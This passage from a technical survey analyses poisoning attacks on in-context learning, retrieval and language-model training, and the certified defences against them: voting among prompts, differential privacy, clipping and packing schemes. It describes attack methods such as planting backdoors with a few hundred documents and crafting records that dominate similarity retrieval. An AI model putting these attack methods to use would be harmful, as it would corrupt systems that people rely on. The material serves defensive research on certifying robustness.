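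These language models are now several generations old. A follow-up, *From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025), reports that similar edits changed 67% of a model's labels for tweets about a respiratory virus. This is not usable evidence about a real language model, because the paper describes using a placeholder function to simulate the model's predictions, and accuracy rose from 33% to 37% under poisoning.

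More recent tests cover tabular models such as TabPFN, which are transformers that read the labelled rows of a table as demonstrations. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on 49 datasets. Under the most damaging poisoning condition in the study, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. In this comparison, learning from the prompt was no more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary training.

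The effect depends heavily on what the attacker may do to the rows. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that rows with an artificial backdoor trigger can be highly effective, but that an attacker who could only select genuine, correctly labelled rows near the boundary between classes caused no systematic harm. Correct examples misled the GPT-2 models in the Nadal test, but there the attacker could repeat the same statement as often as necessary.

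### Defences trained into the learner

A developer can also train a model on corrupted prompts so that it learns to discount bad demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues attacked their transformer during training and taught it to give the correct answer anyway. Training with three corrupted demonstrations per prompt made the model considerably more robust to attacks that corrupted seven, especially attacks on the features. Adding 100,000 adversarial steps after ordinary training worked about as well as 500,000 adversarial steps from scratch. Accuracy on clean prompts fell only slightly after training against feature attacks, and moderately after training against label attacks. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts against one method of attack, so a better attack might still succeed.

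*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) shows how much such protection depends on the attacks used in training. Its transformer repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown average rewards, and the prompt records its past choices and observed rewards. An attacker falsifies the observed rewards for 40% of the choices. The table gives the regret over 500 choices, which is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

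| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random changes to rewards | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer, ordinary training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB, designed for corrupted rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training helped greatly against attackers trained to exploit the learner, but not against random changes. An adaptive attacker, who reacts to the learner's earlier choices, raised the protected transformer's regret to 88.1, close to the unprotected one's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret to 37.1. In all these tests the attacker corrupts the context, and the results are averages with no proven worst-case bound.

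*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) proves a result about corrupted demonstrations for a linear transformer and for Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. After training on prompts with outliers, the linear transformer predicts accurately only if fewer than half of the demonstrations are outliers, while Mamba can tolerate a share close to 100%. The theorem requires outliers in new prompts to contain a combination of patterns seen in training, so it does not cover an attacker who can choose any corruption.

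Other work defends against attacks on the query. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) gradually replace rows in a tabular model's prompt with adversarially perturbed ones, without changing the weights. This improved robustness to query attacks on several benchmarks, though the evidence is also empirical.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) contains the strongest theorem. Each task has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means. The model reads clean demonstrations, and the attacker then moves the query by up to a fixed distance.

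A small example shows why ordinary training fails here. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the positive class, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The best classifier for clean data divides each mean by its variance, so it gives the features weights of 1 and 10, and the average score is 2. An attacker who can move one feature by 0.2 can cancel that score by moving the second. A robust classifier adds a constant to both variances before dividing. If the constant is large, the weights are roughly in the ratio 1 to 0.1. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the average score is 1.01, and the same attacker can lower it by only 0.2.

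Kumano proves that a linear transformer with enough layers learns this correction if its pretraining includes attacks on the query. With N pretraining prompts of L demonstrations each, its excess error over the best possible classifier against the same attacker is on the order of 1/√N + 1/L. Pretraining without attacks leaves a fixed gap in all but the simplest cases, however much data it uses. The guarantee assumes that the attacker moves each query in the worst allowed way, but it covers only the average error over queries.

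In experiments, adversarial pretraining also made six-layer softmax transformers more robust on image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256 photographs, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

The theorem does not extend to corrupted demonstrations. In the family of models Kumano uses to explain the result, the prediction is linear in the demonstrations' labels, so one unbounded label could still move the prediction to any value.

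## Do private in-context learning methods certify their answers?

When all the demonstrations share one prompt, a single bad one can determine the answer. Methods for private in-context learning avoid this by dividing the demonstrations among several prompts and combining the results. The papers that introduce these methods prove privacy guarantees. The poisoning certificates below were derived independently of these papers, except for one published certificate for retrieved passages.

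### A noisy vote among prompts

Wu and colleagues call their method DP-ICL. For classification, it answers each question in four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the private demonstrations, including each one with the same small probability.
2. Split the sample into disjoint groups.
3. Put each group in its own prompt, together with the question, and ask the language model for a label.
4. Count the votes for each label, add independent Gaussian noise to every count, and release the label with the highest noisy count.

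The main experiments used about ten groups of four demonstrations. The privacy guarantee covers the answers to 10,000 questions together, with δ = 0.0001. The table gives percentage accuracy for two GPT-3 models, the larger being Davinci.

| Task and model | No demonstrations | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Vote without noise | One ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Babbage | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
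| News topics, Babbage | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| Question types, Babbage | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| Question types, Davinci | 79.6 | 73.3 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 79.1 |

At ε = 3, the noise lowers accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On news topics, the vote without noise is over 13 points more accurate than a single prompt with four demonstrations, so a vote might be worth using even without an attacker. But at ε = 1, Davinci classifies question types less accurately than it does with no demonstrations.

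### How many corrupted demonstrations a vote survives

Suppose eight groups vote for the correct label and two for another. Each demonstration is in only one group, so corrupting one can change only one vote, however persuasive its text is. At worst, the vote is 6 to 4 after two corruptions and tied after three. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, if the winning label leads by m votes, it stays the same after k corruptions as long as k < m/2.

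This rule assumes that the attacker only replaces demonstrations and that each replacement goes into the same group as the demonstration it replaced. If the attacker can also insert or delete demonstrations, the defender needs a fixed assignment, such as Levine and Feizi's, to keep the other demonstrations in their groups. The rule also covers only the demonstrations. A malicious instruction in the question or a backdoor in the model's weights would reach every group.

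The next table shows what happens to the 8 to 2 vote when the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2 to each count. The difference between the two noisy counts has standard deviation 2√2, so a margin of m gives the correct label with probability Φ(m/(2√2)).

| Corrupted demonstrations | Votes | Probability of releasing the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 0.92 |
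| 2 | 6 to 4 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 5 to 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 0.24 |

The correct label remains more likely as long as it leads the count, so the smoothed prediction has the same certified radius as the plain vote. The noise only makes the released answer less reliable, so a defender who cares about poisoning but not privacy should leave it out.

The Gaussian formula from the section on certified radii gives the same result. One changed vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. This moves the counts a Euclidean distance of √2, or μ = 0.71 standard deviations of the noise. On clean data Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.12, and 2.12/0.71 is 3, so the formula certifies any number of corruptions below 3. Repeatedly applying a single pair (ε, δ) certifies only one corruption at δ = 0.0001, where one noisy answer has an ε of about 2.5.

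The guarantee over 10,000 answers is weaker still as a certificate, though it can cover an outcome that depends on all of them. Suppose that on clean data the method has a 5% chance of scoring below some target accuracy on those questions. At ε = 1, group privacy keeps that chance below one half after two additions or removals, which is enough to cover replacing one demonstration. At ε = 3, it can't guarantee this after even one addition.

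Counting votes gives each answer its own certificate, and the defender can certify any number of answers this way. However, the exact counts are not private, so publishing the radius computed from them would reveal information about the demonstrations. The defender can still use the radius internally, for instance to send close votes to a human.

The size of the groups also matters. Splitting forty demonstrations into ten groups can certify a unanimous answer against at most four corruptions. Putting each demonstration in its own prompt could raise that limit to 19, if the model can learn the task from a single example.

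### Random samples protect a large database

The rule counts corrupted demonstrations in the prompts, but an attacker may have to corrupt many more in the database to get enough selected. For news topics, Wu and colleagues draw about 40 of 8,000 demonstrations for each question. If an attacker replaces 80 of the 8,000, a sample contains 0.4 corrupted demonstrations on average, and fewer than 1% of samples contain three or more. So if every clean sample would give at least eight of ten votes to the correct label, the plain vote is still correct for over 99% of samples.

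Most randomly sampled demonstrations also have little to do with the question. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) instead retrieves the demonstrations most similar to the question, splits them into groups and takes the same noisy vote. In the paper's experiments, this gave substantially better results than random sampling for the same privacy guarantee.

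Retrieving records by similarity to the question also makes targeted poisoning much easier. An attacker who knows the question can write records that closely resemble it, and the search will retrieve all of them. Three such records are enough to tie an 8 to 2 vote. With random sampling, the attacker would have to corrupt about 600 of the 8,000 records to get an average of three into the prompts.

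A poisoned record can also displace a clean record from the search results. Koskela and colleagues limit this effect by requiring that changing one record in the database changes at most one retrieved example. An exhaustive search meets this requirement, but a faster approximate search might not, and they leave that case for future work.

This condition applies to the retrieved set, but the certificate also depends on how the defender divides that set into groups. Suppose the defender sorts 40 retrieved examples by similarity and puts the first four in one group, the next four in another, and so on. A poisoned record at the top of the list shifts one example across every group boundary, so all ten votes might change. Assigning each record to a group at random, or by a fixed rule that depends only on the record, avoids this problem.

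A poisoned record can also affect answers indirectly through the privacy budget. The method stops using a record once the record's budget is used up, and in the classification experiments each record could be used only once. If a poisoned record displaces a clean one from the set retrieved for the first question, the clean record stays available and may displace another from the second question, and so on. With single-use records, the poisoned and clean databases still differ by at most one available record at each step, so each answer loses at most one vote. But one poisoned record can affect many answers even though the method retrieves it only once, and a privacy calculation that counts privacy loss only for retrieved records would miss the later effects.

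The noise can also overwhelm such a small vote. Koskela and colleagues report that ε = 0.5 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 10, the same as the number of votes. In a task with six labels, the method would then release the winning label only about 45% of the time, even if the vote were unanimous.

### Adding up probabilities instead of votes

A vote ignores how confident the model is. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, use that information. Their method normally prompts the model once per demonstration and records the logarithm of the probability it gives to each label. It clips these values to the range from −2 to 0, adds them up for each label, and draws the answer at random with

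Pr[label] ∝ e^{ε · (label's total)/4}.

(The published definition sets values outside the range to zero, which would give very unlikely labels the highest possible score. The reported results fit ordinary clipping at −2, so this is probably an error in the text.)

With eight demonstrations and ε = 4, this method classified 86.3% of news articles correctly, compared with 65.5% for a noisy vote and 87.5% for an ordinary prompt without privacy. With 25 demonstrations, the gap between this method and the noisy vote was much smaller, at 87.0% against 85.3%. Here ε covers a single answer, while in DP-ICL it covers 10,000 answers, so the two methods' values of ε are not comparable.

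Clipping limits the effect of a corrupted demonstration, which at worst gives the correct label −2 and a wrong label 0. The demonstrations are a fixed set, not retrieved, so a poisoned one cannot change which others the method uses.

The model's confidence determines whether the totals are more robust than votes. Suppose there are two labels and eight demonstrations, and the model gives the correct label the same probability whichever clean demonstration it is given.

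| Probability of the correct label | Corruptions a plain vote survives | Corruptions the totals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 |

When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, a clean demonstration gives that label a lead of only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A corrupted demonstration can give the wrong label a lead of 2, almost five times as much, whereas the two demonstrations would count equally in a plain vote. The extra information that improves accuracy therefore also gives the attacker an advantage when the model is unsure.

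Romijnders and colleagues also measured how much the noise reduces accuracy. In one test, a model that reads images had to learn invented names for five kinds of object, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With four demonstrations, a plain vote had an accuracy of 76.0%, but privacy noise at ε = 1 reduced this to 28.8%. With 20 demonstrations, the noise reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 69.8%. A defender who only needs a poisoning certificate can avoid this loss.

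### Help from public examples

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) uses public examples to improve longer answers. The method prompts the model with private examples and, separately, with public ones. It converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then groups the vectors with a private clustering algorithm. It picks the public response nearest the centre of each of the largest clusters. The model then chooses among these responses, guided by one public example in the prompt.

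The private clustering limits the influence of a private record, and random sampling gives a poisoned record little control over which others appear. No simple margin rule applies to the clusters, so a certificate has to come from group privacy. As in the DP-ICL example, an outcome that fails 5% of the time on clean data could withstand two changed private records at ε = 1.

The public records have no such limit. Every candidate comes from a prompt with public examples, and the example in the final prompt can affect the choice directly. An attacker who controls that example might determine the answer without violating the privacy guarantee. The certificate therefore requires clean public data, but public data is often the easiest to poison.

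Joo and colleagues replaced the public data with 100 uninformative examples, though they did not test an attack. At ε = 1, the BLEU score on medical questions, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 22.2 to 17.4. Prompts with ordinary public examples from a different website and no private data scored 21.6, so poor public data can lower the score more than private data raises it.

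### Certificates for retrieved passages

One version of DP-ICL extends the vote to short written answers by counting words. The model answers the question once per group, and the method counts how many responses contain each word. The model then writes a final answer from the most frequent words. On questions about invoices and similar documents, with 100 groups, the word-overlap score was 59.9 at ε = 1, compared with 62.4 without noise and 50.7 for one ordinary prompt.

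A corrupted demonstration changes one response, which can lower a selected word's count by 1 and raise an unselected word's count by 1. If the method selects a fixed number of words without noise, the selection stays the same after k corruptions when the counts of the least frequent selected word and the most frequent unselected word differ by more than 2k. For example, if every selected word appears in at least 60 responses and every other word in at most 25, the selection stays the same after 17 corruptions. The final answer also stays the same if the model generates it deterministically from the question and the selected words.

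Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a certificate for a closely related method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using passages that a search system finds. In their method, the model responds to each passage separately, so a malicious passage cannot affect how it reads the others. The method then combines the responses, either by keeping keywords that appear in enough of them or by merging the model's next-word predictions. For some questions, the researchers prove that the answer remains accurate whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of the retrieved passages.

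This certificate needs no privacy noise and is more flexible than the gap rule, which requires the selected words to stay the same. Xiang and colleagues certify a question if every answer an attacker could cause is good enough. Their budget is the number of malicious passages among those retrieved, so a few well-designed passages could use it up, as with nearest-neighbour search.

### Randomising the labels in a single prompt

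*Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the labels private from an untrusted language model. It applies randomised response, as in the private surveys discussed earlier, to each label before adding it to the prompt. With two classes and 32 demonstrations, about nine labels flip at ε = 1 and one or two at ε = 3. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3.5 classified 94.5% of film reviews correctly at ε = 3, compared with 95.8% without flips.

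This is the same noise that Rosenfeld and colleagues used to certify classifiers against flipped labels, and it gives a similar certificate here. If 99% of the random draws give the same answer, group privacy certifies that answer against three flipped labels at ε = 1 and one at ε = 3. But to establish the 99% figure, the defender would have to draw the labels many times, and each draw reveals more about the true labels, so a hundred draws at ε = 1 would raise the total ε to 100.

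The certificate also depends on who randomises the labels. If the database owner does, an attacker's false label is randomised like the rest. If contributors randomise their own labels, an attacker can skip that step, as in the attacks on private surveys that Cao and colleagues studied.

Nothing limits the text of a demonstration. All the demonstrations share one prompt, so a corrupted text might determine the answer even if its label is correct. The film reviews that He and colleagues poisoned worked this way.

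False labels can be harmful too. When Zheng and colleagues reversed every label, GPT-3.5's accuracy on film reviews fell from 55% with four demonstrations to 31% with 32. With more demonstrations, the model relied more on the labels in the prompt and less on its training.

### An audit of the privacy claims

In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026) tested how much one demonstration can change the output of these methods. They built two sets of demonstrations that differed in one record and asked the model directly whether that record was present. Because the noise enters only after the model answers, they could run the model 10,000 to 50,000 times without noise and then simulate hundreds of thousands of noisy results. They converted their success rate at guessing whether the record was present into a lower bound on ε, at 95% confidence.

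The table gives the results for an auditor who sees only the final output. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify news by topic for the classification methods and to summarize conversations for the others.

| Claimed ε | Noisy vote | Private PoEtry | Average of response vectors | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.63 | 2.81 | 3.67 |
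| 8 | 7.88 | 6.72 | 5.61 | 6.62 |
| 16 | 15.06 | 7.65 | 10.97 | 7.67 |

For the noisy vote, the measured ε almost equals the claimed one, so better privacy accounting could hardly enlarge the certificate. Simple audits of private training measure a much smaller ε than the proven one, such as 0.47 for a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image at a proven ε of 10. Other records and many random steps obscure a record's effect in training, whereas one demonstration can fully control its group's vote. The number of trials limits the measured ε for Private PoEtry and word counts at ε = 16. For the response vectors, Xia and colleagues could not find two sentences whose vectors were as far apart as the worst case allows.

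The auditors chose a question that made the record's influence as visible as possible. On an ordinary question, a poisoned demonstration might not change even its own group's vote.

The audit also found two errors in the original analysis of DP-ICL. First, the analysis uses a textbook formula for the noise in the vote that is not valid for large ε, and at a claimed ε of 16 the measured value reached 17.3. This probably doesn't affect the accuracy results above, because Wu and colleagues calculated the noise for those numerically and went no higher than ε = 8. Second, for the method that averages response vectors, the analysis assumes that one record can move the average by at most 1. With a single group, one record can move the average by 2, and the measured ε was then about 25 at a claimed 16.

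Such errors would carry over to a certificate calculated from the claimed ε, but not to the margin rule for the plain vote, because that rule uses only the vote counts.

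## Where do the bounds loosen when the data are sequences?

A certificate covers a fixed number of changed records, but an attacker who poisons text writes documents, and the training software determines how many records each document is split into. A certificate for 39 records may therefore cover only a few documents. Sequences also weaken guarantees when the model is in use, because attention lets one token affect all the others and a long answer gives an attack many chances to succeed.

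### How many records is a poisoned document?

If each training sequence is a record and each document spans m sequences, k poisoned documents change mk records. Group privacy then multiplies ε by mk. With m = 3, the earlier certificate for 39 changed records at ε = 0.1 covers only 13 documents.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained with DP-SGD. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The software packs documents into these sequences, so short documents may share one and a long document may be split across several. It can also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

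Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length touches two or three sequences, depending on where it starts, and seven copies of it could touch up to 21. The 250 documents that planted their backdoor could therefore change between 500 and 5,250 records.

*VaultGemma* treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in whether one sequence contributes to training or is blanked out. Replacing a sequence doubles ε from 2 to 4, which could raise a 1% chance of failure to 55%. So the published ε cannot certify a 99% vote against even one replaced sequence.

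The full privacy profile supports a larger radius. Training took 100,000 steps with σ ≈ 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch, from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. That is about 12.7 billion sequences, so the sampling probability q is about 0.00004. At such low noise, a better Gaussian approximation than the earlier one is

μ = q · √(T(e^{1/σ²} − 1)),

which gives μ ≈ 0.047. A 99% vote would then survive about 49 added or removed sequences, or 16 to 24 of the poisoned documents if each appeared once. This is still far below 250, and the privacy was already expensive. The model answered 11% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size.

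The table shows how the choice of record affects the guarantee against one attacker who contributes ten documents of 1,680 tokens, each used once.

| Record | Records changed | Total ε at 0.1 per record |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 16,800 | 1,680 |
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 20 to 30 | 2 to 3 |
| Document | 10 | 1 |
| User | 1 | 0.1 |

As in federated learning, the same ε is harder to reach for a larger unit.

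A similar question arises in reinforcement learning when one prompt produces several responses. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026), a language model writes eight responses to each training problem, a program checks them against a reference answer, and training favours the correct ones. If the learner clipped each response's gradient separately, one problem could change the gradient sum by eight times the clipping threshold, and an ε of 0.5 per response would become 4 for the problem.

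Zhao and colleagues combine the eight responses to each problem into one gradient and clip it once, so one problem can change the summed gradient by at most the clipping threshold. An attacker who plants a wrong reference answer may change all eight rewards but still changes only one record. The bound holds because the method compares each response only with others to the same problem. If it normalised rewards across the whole batch, one poisoned problem could change every other problem's gradient.

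On two mathematics benchmarks, training at ε = 8 kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from non-private training, but that ε is too large to certify a 99% vote. In an earlier test on one of the benchmarks, the noise for ε = 1, which allows a radius of three added or removed problems, lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points more.

### Overlapping windows

One corrupted value can also enter training many times because the training examples overlap. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) study models that learn from long series, such as traffic measurements, in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*. Each training example is a window cut from a series, with L_C steps of context followed by L_F steps to predict. A window can start at almost any step, so one reading may appear in L_C + L_F windows. With hourly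 data, two days of context and a one-day forecast, that is 72 windows. If each window counted as one record, group privacy would multiply ε by 72.

This is too pessimistic when training uses only a random selection of windows. Schuchardt and colleagues draw some of the series at random for each batch and then draw λ windows from each. With λ = 1, a selected series of length L contributes a window containing the false reading with probability at most

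r = (L_C + L_F)/(L − L_F + 1).

If each batch includes a fraction ρ of the series, the false reading affects a step with probability ρr. When it does, it changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most twice the clipping threshold, because the corrupted window replaces a clean one. We can then do the privacy accounting as for DP-SGD, with ρr as the sampling probability.

One calculation by Schuchardt and colleagues uses 320 series, r = 0.1 and batches of 32 windows, each from a different series, so a false reading affects 1% of steps. If the batch instead held eight windows from each of four series, the reading would affect only 0.7% of steps, but in about a third of those it would appear in at least two windows, whose gradients can point in the same direction. They prove that taking one window per series leaks least in a single pass through the series in fixed order. In their calculations,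 it also does better over long runs with random selection.

The guarantee also depends on how the false readings are spaced. With 72-hour windows, 24 consecutive hourly readings can appear in at most 95 windows, but 24 widely separated readings can appear in 1,728. The guarantee can therefore be much stronger for a sensor that fails for a day than for one that makes 24 isolated errors.

If the attacker can change each reading by at most v, adding fresh noise to the windows also helps, for the same reason that adding noise to training images does. Noise with a standard deviation of 2v reduces the 1% in the example to about 0.2%.

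The resulting models were still useful. On traffic data, the best model's forecast error rose from 0.124 without privacy to 0.157 at ε = 0.5, while repeating the seasonal pattern gave 0.251. At that ε, a prediction with 99% of the vote would still win after seven false readings. Schuchardt and colleagues leave the extension to language models for future work.

### Insertions that shift later records

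Suppose the training software joins all documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens. If an attacker inserts a 100-token document near the beginning, every later cut falls 100 tokens earlier in the original text. This changes almost every training sequence, so one short document can change billions of records. Replacing a document with another of the same length would change only the sequences that contain it.

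A sequence-level guarantee still holds in this case, but it is useless against the insertion. One fix is to start every document in a new sequence and pad the unused space. A 1,680-token document then affects exactly two sequences, but 18% of their space is left empty.

Packing by content wastes less space. The software can assign each document to a bin using a fixed function of its text, then join the documents in each bin and cut them into sequences. If a bin holds 20 sequences, inserting a short document changes at most those 20 and may add one more. Levine and Feizi's rule for dividing training data works for the same reason.

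Zhao and colleagues define neighbouring datasets over a fixed number of slots, each of which is empty or holds one problem, so filling an empty slot does not shift the other problems. Filling a slot also leaves the divisor in the gradient update unchanged, which avoids the batch-size error that audits found in some private-training software.

Insertions can cause the same problem inside a prompt. If a model encodes each token's position, adding a demonstration at the start changes the vectors for every later demonstration. A bound that allows one demonstration to change while the others stay fixed does not cover this attack.

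### Attention across many tokens and layers

Earlier bounds limited one demonstration's influence in a single attention layer. In a deeper model, a corrupted token can change the other tokens' vectors, which then affect the next layer. A Lipschitz constant measures this effect as the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input.

For one attention head reading n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that this factor is at most

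√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

V is the matrix that produces the head's outputs, and A is the matrix that determines its attention scores. The bound grows in proportion to √n. If R and the norms of both matrices are 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000.

If all n tokens attend mostly to the same token, moving that token by a distance d moves each of the n outputs by about d, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new outputs is about d√n. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for which sensitivity grew like √n in BERT and an untrained GPT-2. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, sensitivity grew more slowly, roughly like n^{1/4}. In a pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors were larger in longer inputs.

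Another of their bounds does not depend on length:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^{2‖A‖R²}.

This is about 30 when all the quantities are 1 but about 15 billion when ‖A‖R² is 10, so it is useful only if attention scores stay small.

The simplest way to bound a deep model is to multiply the factors for its layers. Twelve layers with a factor of 39 each give a bound of about 10¹⁹. The true figure is probably far smaller, since one input is unlikely to cause the worst case in every layer. But a useful certificate would need a proof of the smaller figure.

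Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, prove what looks like the opposite result, that one demonstration's influence shrinks as the prompt grows. For a D-layer transformer and a prompt with m − 1 demonstrations and a query, replacing one demonstration moves the prediction by at most

4((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D / (2m − 1).

(The published theorem has 2 instead of 4. Its proof assumes that the changed input and label move by a total of at most 2, but each can move by 2 within a ball of radius 1.)

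The theorem assumes that the input and label vectors have length at most 1, that the other weight matrices do not lengthen vectors, that attention scores stay between −Γ/2 and Γ/2, and that the query stays the same. The table gives the bound for 999 demonstrations.

| Layers | Γ = 0.1 | Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.021 | 1.3 million |

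The model's outputs have length at most 1, so two predictions can never differ by more than 2, and a bound above 2 is useless. At Γ = 1, the bound exceeds 2 by the fifth layer. At Γ = 0.1, it stays useful for 12 layers, but the largest attention weight can then be only 11% greater than the smallest, which leaves the model little ability to pick out relevant demonstrations.

Whether length helps depends on how large the attention scores are compared with its logarithm. Li and colleagues consider a corrupted token that matches the query while the other tokens are unrelated to it. If matching tokens score Γ and the rest score 0, the corrupted token's weight is

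1 / (2 + (n − 2)e^{−Γ}).

The weight reaches one third when Γ = ln(n − 2), which is about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. Castin and colleagues' worst case begins at almost the same point, when their measure of the possible spread in scores exceeds ln(n − 1). They estimate that this spread is in the hundreds or thousands for pretrained BERT and GPT-2, so the threshold does little to rule out the worst case in real models.

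Causal masking, which stops a token from attending to later ones, gives early demonstrations more influence. Li and colleagues' theorem does not include a mask. Suppose every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Changing the first token then moves the first output by the full change, the second by half of it, the third by a third, and so on. Over 1,999 tokens, these movements total about eight times the original change. Without a mask, they would total the original change.

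The bound also weakens when the items in a prompt depend on one another. In a record of a physical system over time, disturbing one step changes all the later ones. Li and colleagues extend their result to systems in which disturbances die out, but the divisor in the bound is then roughly the number of steps after the disturbance, not the length of the prompt. For a disturbance ten steps before the end of a 1,000-step prompt, the divisor is about 10 instead of 1,000.

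In experiments with the GPT-2 architecture, Li and colleagues replaced the first demonstration with a random one whose label had the wrong sign. Beyond a certain prompt length, the harm decreased as they added clean demonstrations. Training on noisy labels also made linear-regression models more stable. But Anwar and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause more harm than a random example does. Li and colleagues' tests were also too short to establish that influence falls in proportion to 1/m.

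### Why a long answer can have the radius of its weakest step

Li and colleagues also show that changing the last token can move an attention layer's output by at least a fifth as much, however long the prompt is. When a model writes an answer, the last token is usually one it has just generated. If an attack changes one generated token, a long prompt may do little to stop the next one from changing too.

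A privacy guarantee for generated text must cover every token. Suppose each token is generated with ε = 0.1 for a change to one demonstration. The probability of a particular 100-token answer is the product of 100 conditional probabilities, and the change can multiply each of them by up to e^{0.1}. The total ε is 10, so the answer's probability could increase by a factor of about 22,000.

A small δ allows a better total. Romijnders and colleagues use a composition formula for T tokens with a privacy parameter of ε₀ each:

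ε = Tε₀(e^{ε₀} − 1) + ε₀√(2T · ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.00001, 100 tokens with ε₀ = 0.1 each have a total ε of 5.9 instead of 10. To keep the total at 1, ε₀ would have to be about 0.02. With eight demonstrations and the clipping range from the previous section, the method would then make the best possible token only 8% more likely than the worst, which is far too little for coherent text.

A vote without noise avoids this sum. Suppose each group of demonstrations has its own prompt and proposes the next token, the most popular token wins, and the system adds it to every prompt. Let rₜ be the number of corrupted demonstrations that the vote at step t can withstand when the answer so far is unchanged. Then the whole answer withstands

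r = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_T).

The proof is by induction on the tokens, for any attack that corrupts at most r demonstrations. No text has been generated before the first step, and r ≤ r₁, so the first token stays the same. If the first t − 1 tokens are unchanged, every group without a corrupted demonstration gets the same prompt as it would without the attack and produces the same vote. Since r ≤ rₜ, token t is unchanged too.

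For example, if ten groups produce winning margins of 10, 8, 6 and 4 votes at successive steps, the steps withstand 4, 3, 2 and 1 corruptions, so the four-token answer withstands one. The argument requires each demonstration to stay in its group and each group to vote deterministically. It also applies to systems that merge next-token predictions from separate groups of retrieved passages, as in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, provided that every merged choice has a certificate.

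Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use the same rule for models trained on separate parts of a dataset. They point out that a token's certificate assumes the preceding text is fixed, so it is not valid on its own. Their published proof shows only that an attack strong enough to break the weakest step would change the answer. The induction above proves that a smaller attack cannot change it.

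They split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and trained a model on each. The table shows how many tokens at the start of an answer they could certify, on average, against 1, 5 or 9 changed preference records.

| Model and vote | 1 record | 5 records | 9 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
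| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

The certified text is short because one close vote ends the guarantee. If each vote independently had a 90% chance of withstanding the attack, only about one in 38,000 answers of 100 tokens would be fully certified. Because Ghitu and Wicker sampled tokens at a low temperature, a strict certificate would also require fixing the random numbers in advance.

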